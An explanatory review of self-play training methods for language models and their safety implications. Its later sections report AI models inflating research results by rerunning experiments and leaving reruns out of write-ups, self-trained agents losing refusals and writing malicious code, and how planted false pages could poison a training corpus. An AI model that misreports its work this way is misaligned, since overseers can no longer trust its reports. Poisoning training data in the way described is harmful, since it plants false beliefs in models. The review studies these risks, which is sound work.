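The model that writes SPELL's questions also writes their reference answers, as in SPICE. To avoid penalizing a correct answer for different wording, SPELL accepts a response if it contains the reference answer or if the model judges the two equivalent in a majority of eight votes. This is less strict than SPICE's exact matching, but it gives the model's judgment more influence over the reward.

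Yang's team tested SPELL on 12 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They also trained the models on a fixed set of questions that DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, had written from the same documents. The table gives three of the base models' average gains on six long-document benchmarks, with inputs of up to 16,000 tokens.

| Base model | Fixed questions from DeepSeek-R1 | SPELL |
|---|---:|---:|
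| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.1 | 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 12.6 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.2 | 9.1 |

Adapting the questions to the solver made no difference for the smallest of these models and added about two points for the others. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model already trained to reason at length, SPELL added 2.0 points and the fixed questions added nothing. These margins are similar to, or slightly smaller than, SPICE's lead over its fixed question writer. They suggest that adaptive questions help, but fixed questions produced most of the improvement on the base models.

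### Tasks written as programs

In SPADE, the successor to SPICE, Liu and colleagues had the model write each task as a Python program that also checks whether the player has succeeded. The training games drew on 10,000 mathematical and 5,000 scientific documents, and a second set of tasks involving software tools drew on 15,000 documents about code.

SPADE also changes the question writer's reward. For each task, the model writes a hint that gives the key idea but not the answer, then attempts the task 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it. The difference in average reward estimates how much a better strategy would help. An impossible task should score near zero because the hint doesn't make it solvable. A question that can only be answered by guessing, such as which month an engineer replaced the tank's drain valve, should also score near zero unless the hint gives away part of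 the answer.

Measuring how much a hint helps addresses a weakness of SPICE's pass-rate reward, but the hint's benefit determines only 40% of SPADE's reward. The other 60% depends on how often the model wins without the hint, and is highest when it wins 40% to 60% of the time. The hint measure also worked poorly on the smaller models, where the estimated benefit was below zero for long stretches of training.

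SPADE raised the average score on eight tests by 5.2 points for a model with four billion parameters, 5.7 for one with eight billion and 8.1 for one with 30 billion. These averages were 1.6, 1.7 and 5.3 points higher than those from the best fixed collection of tasks. More than 80% of the largest model's improvement came from four tests made up of automatically generated puzzles, which resemble the training games more than the other tests do. On the other four, which cover mathematics, science and programming, it gained 2.9 points on average. Tool-use training raised the same model's scores on three benchmarks by 3.6 to 13.9 points, with the largest gain on the benchmark whose tasks were most like the training tasks.

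Because the tasks were programs, Liu's team could also look for changes that a pass rate doesn't show. During the main 30-billion-parameter run, the share of physics tasks that began by printing the governing formula fell from 25% to 5%. The question writer's instructions stayed the same, so training probably caused the change. The SPICE paper has no evidence this strong that a question writer can learn to set more demanding tasks. Late in training, though, only about a third of the tasks had a win rate between 20% and 80%.

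A program applies its rules consistently, but the model wrote those rules, and if they test for the wrong condition, the program will reward the wrong behavior every time. SPADE checks that each program runs, and for tool-use tasks it also asks a language model whether each goal is achievable. Its main comparisons are with fixed collections of tasks, not SPICE, so they don't show how much its design improves on SPICE's.

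Liu has also become more cautious about what limits such systems. With SPICE, Liu argued that the limit was the corpus. SPADE acknowledges that the model can't write tasks more complex than it can express, so the limit also depends on the model's size.

### What each method takes from outside

| Method | Source of subject matter | Source of the correct answer | Check on the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
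| SPICE | Fixed collection of documents | The model, using the document | Format and pass rate |
| WIST | Web pages found by topic | The model, using the page | Format and pass rate |
| SOAR | The model's memory | The model | Progress on real problems with known answers |
| Search Self-play | Web search | A prepared list | An attempt with the search results visible |
| SPELL | Sets of documents | The model, using the documents | Format, pass rate and need for the documents |
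| SPADE | Documents and a memory of earlier tasks | A program that the model writes | Running the program, win rate and the benefit of a hint |

SPICE and WIST take topics and starting facts from outside the model. Search Self-play takes the answer from outside and has the model come up with a question for it. SOAR takes no outside subject matter, but it has the strongest outside check of the four because it uses real problems to test whether the questions were useful.

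These sources can be combined, as in INFUSER, which uses documents along with a reward for improving the solver on target problems. A version of SPICE that did the same would rely more on human-written problems, but it might not need many. In SOAR's MATH experiments, the teacher learned from 359 hard problems, far fewer than a typical RLVR training set contains.

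## How much of the improvement is the model's own, and what that means for safety

A SPICE model gets its topics and starting facts from text that people wrote, so only part of its improvement is its own. The size of that part matters because of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a more capable successor, which then designs a better one. If each generation is also better at designing the next, progress could speed up with little human involvement, leaving people less time to notice and correct mistakes. SPICE automates only a small part of recursive self-improvement.

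### Who decides what

| Part of the process | Who or what decides it in SPICE |
|---|---|
| Questions and their format | The model, following people's instructions |
| Reference answers | The model, using a document |
| Changes to the parameters | A fixed algorithm, using the model's outputs |
| Corpus | People |
| Prompts, rewards and answer checker | People |
| Training algorithm | People |
| Model size and length of training | People |

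Under full recursive self-improvement, AI would handle every row. SPICE's model handles the first two and influences the third. It can't replace a badly designed reward or switch to a larger network when its progress slows.

SPICE contains a small feedback loop, because the updated model writes the next batch of questions. Recursive self-improvement would also require the model to get better at causing improvement. To test for that, Liu's team could take Challengers from several points in training and use each one to train a fresh copy of the base model. If the copies improved more with later Challengers, the model would be getting better at causing improvement. Each Challenger would need some time to adjust to the weaker Reasoner, because its questions might otherwise be too hard.

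The last column below gives a rough estimate of how much the model's own question writing adds. It shows how much of SPICE's benchmark gain remains after subtracting the gain from training with the fixed 32-billion-parameter question writer.

| Base model | Gain with fixed writer | Gain with SPICE | Share of SPICE's gain left over |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.2 | 9.1 | 21% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.6 | 5.7 | 54% |
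| OctoThinker-3B | 6.3 | 10.5 | 40% |
| OctoThinker-8B | 7.7 | 11.9 | 35% |

A model that wrote none of its own questions still got about half to four fifths of the benefit. These shares are rough because they come from single training runs.

### Writing problems and inventing methods

SPICE could still speed up AI research by reducing the need for human-written problems. A laboratory that wanted to train a model in geology could start as soon as it had suitable text, without first paying geologists to write thousands of questions. The time saved depends on what limits the laboratory's progress. If it lacks computing power, SPICE makes the shortage worse, because the model has to generate the questions as well as the answers.

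SPICE doesn't test whether a model can invent a better training method, which recursive self-improvement would require. Epoch AI, a research group, tested this directly in October 2026 (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to develop a new technique for training a language model further and to beat a strong existing method. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. For comparison, Epoch used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

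On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But Sol's method made training much slower, and at similar running times the figure fell to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not help.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out. Choosing the best of many runs can make a useless method look like an improvement. With a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs, as in CompassPlay's repeats of Absolute Zero, the best of ten runs would typically beat the average by about 1.7 points, nearly as much as SPICE's lead over its best rival on Qwen3-4B.

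Knowing about SDPO did not solve the problem. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the technique without acknowledgment. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the paper's text. This evidence covers only one technique and a handful of attempts, and Owen and Bye stress that models have improved very quickly over the past year. Still, carrying out a research idea seems to be a separate obstacle from coming up with it.

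Progress has been faster on tasks with clearer goals. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They also reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and usually matched or beat skilled people at coding and optimization.

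The same project found models weaker at tasks that call for judgment. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

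SPICE's checker needs a short answer, which choosing a research direction doesn't have, and it can take months to find out whether the choice was good. SPICE might help indirectly by improving general reasoning, but it gives a model no practice at the kind of work METR found hardest.

AI can also speed up research while people still choose the projects. METR examined this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

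Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That assumes AI that helps with engineering will soon be able to run whole research projects. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents did all the engineering for questions taken from unpublished papers, but the papers' authors rejected the results. Those agents, like the models in Epoch's test, may already be out of date. But a twofold speedup with people directing the work doesn't show that the work could continue without human direction.

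### Safety after self-generated training

A model can become less safe without redesigning itself. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied misevolution, their term for harmful changes that arise as a system improves itself, without anyone deliberately training it on harmful examples. Their tests included Absolute Zero models, which had trained on programming puzzles they wrote themselves. The team sent these models harmful requests before and after self-training and measured the share of safe responses. They also asked the versions specialized for programming for malicious code.

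Every model became less safe. To see when this happened, the team repeated Absolute Zero's training on two seven-billion-parameter models for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps. Safety generally declined during training. A short round of safety training afterward raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its starting level.

These results are hard to interpret because the Absolute Zero models started out as base models. A base model may respond to a request for a bomb recipe with useless rambling, which a test for harmful content would probably count as safe. Self-training could then lower the safety score by making the model better at answering all requests. AgentGen, a system trained on automatically generated planning tasks, mostly avoids this problem because it began with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta had already trained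 to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. It also became less safe.

SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practicing tasks based on its recent failures, gave the clearest examples of lost caution. After self-training, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing websites.

Shao and colleagues found that safety declined even when the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. A likely reason is forgetting, since a reward for solving puzzles doesn't preserve refusals. But the main experiments compare each model only with its earlier version, not with a similar model trained on human-written puzzles, so we can't tell from them whether self-generated tasks are worse for safety than other narrow training.

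The team also found large drops in two systems whose parameters stayed the same. SE-Agent, a coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, saved strategies from earlier tasks and reused them. AFlow rearranged the steps an agent follows to improve its coding. The table shows how each responded to requests for malicious code, in percent. The last column shows the results after the team added a short caution to the prompt.

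| System | Response | Before | After | After, with caution |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SE-Agent | Refused | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| SE-Agent | Wrote harmful code | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| AFlow | Refused | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| AFlow | Wrote harmful code | 54.4 | 83.1 | 77.5 |

AFlow's new procedure, which looked harmless, made three attempts at each task and combined the results. The combining step tended to favor the most detailed attempt, which was often the most dangerous one when the request was malicious.

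Zhao's team had already reported a different warning sign in the Absolute Zero paper. While inventing a programming puzzle, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model wrote that the aim was to outsmart both intelligent machines and less intelligent humans, which the team called an "uh-oh moment". One passage is weak evidence of a lasting goal, particularly as the model's task was to write difficult puzzles. But the reward depended only on the puzzle, so nothing in training would have discouraged such reasoning, and developers would have to look for it separately.

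None of these experiments tested SPICE, and the eleven benchmarks in the SPICE paper measure reasoning, not refusals. There are reasons to expect a similar effect, since SPICE rewards only correct answers and questions of the right difficulty, and has no penalty for moving far from the original model. But its experiments began with base models, so a developer could add safety training at the end. That would be harder in the lifelong learning loop that Liu hopes to build, because the model would keep changing after its safety training. A good test would run SPICE on a model that already refuses harmful requests and compare its refusals throughout training with those of a copy trained on human-written problems.

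### Documents as a means of control

Shao and colleagues point out that self-improving systems give developers little control over the training data. Using a corpus restores some of that control, because developers can read the documents before training, remove dangerous subjects and unreliable sites, and keep a record of which document each question came from. If a page turns out to be false, they can find the affected questions and retrain from an earlier checkpoint.

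If all 20,000 documents were the maximum length, they would contain about 90 million words, which would take one person roughly three years to read full-time. Developers would therefore have to rely on automatic filters and samples. They would also need to sample the questions, because the Challenger can make mistakes or write dangerous questions even when the document is harmless. They could estimate the share of questions with false reference answers to within about five percentage points by checking 400 random questions.

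A corpus also gives outsiders a way to influence training. Suppose someone plants pages stating that Mars has three moons, and the Challenger uses three as a reference answer. Training then rewards an unsure Reasoner whenever it answers three, although a Reasoner that always answers two learns nothing from the question.

The model is therefore most vulnerable to false pages on the subjects it knows least about, which are also the subjects where documents should help most. False pages mislead the model through the same process that lets true pages correct it, and neither the reward nor the answer checker checks whether a page is true. If planted pages made up 0.5% of the corpus, SPICE would draw them about 400 times in a full run. Experiments would be needed to show whether that is enough to implant a lasting false belief.

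Models can't yet be trusted to spot planted material on their own. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best of six models refused only 7.28% of the time. When told to check whether each project was safe, it still refused only 69.0% of the time. False statements may be harder to catch than malicious code, since a page about an obscure subject can be wrong without looking suspicious.

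The risk would grow if the Challenger used a search engine, as Liu suggests it could. Developers can inspect a fixed corpus once, but anyone can publish a new web page during training. Requiring two independent sources for each reference answer would help, but it would exclude facts that appear in only one place.

### Whether people should stay involved

Jason Weston, a senior author of SPICE, has argued for keeping people involved in AI self-improvement. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), he and Jakob Foerster describe autonomous self-improvement as dangerous and possibly slow to achieve. They propose building AI that is good at doing research with people, from forming ideas to running experiments, so that people become more capable along with the AI. They expect this to be both faster and safer.

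By contrast, Liu's project page, *SPICE*, presents Liu's work as a series of steps that each remove a constraint, going from fixed games to questions drawn from documents to environments that the agent designs for itself. Liu hopes for an agent "building its own worlds, rather than reading ours". The reasoning is that people can only set tasks they think of, so a system that depends on them may never learn much beyond what they already know. Programs that taught themselves Go did get past that limit. Liu's plan is still less than full recursive self-improvement, because people would continue to design the training algorithm.

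The two positions disagree about whether people mostly slow the research down or improve it by supplying ideas and catching errors that the AI misses. If they mostly slow it down, a laboratory that keeps them involved may fall behind one that doesn't. Otherwise, removing them makes the research worse as well as riskier. The Epoch test supports Weston and Foerster's position for now, since the models needed help with both ideas and errors. It also shows that human involvement isn't enough if people see only what the AI reports. Epoch's researchers found the inflated results by checking the models' work themselves, and anyone who had relied on the write-ups would have believed that both methods worked.
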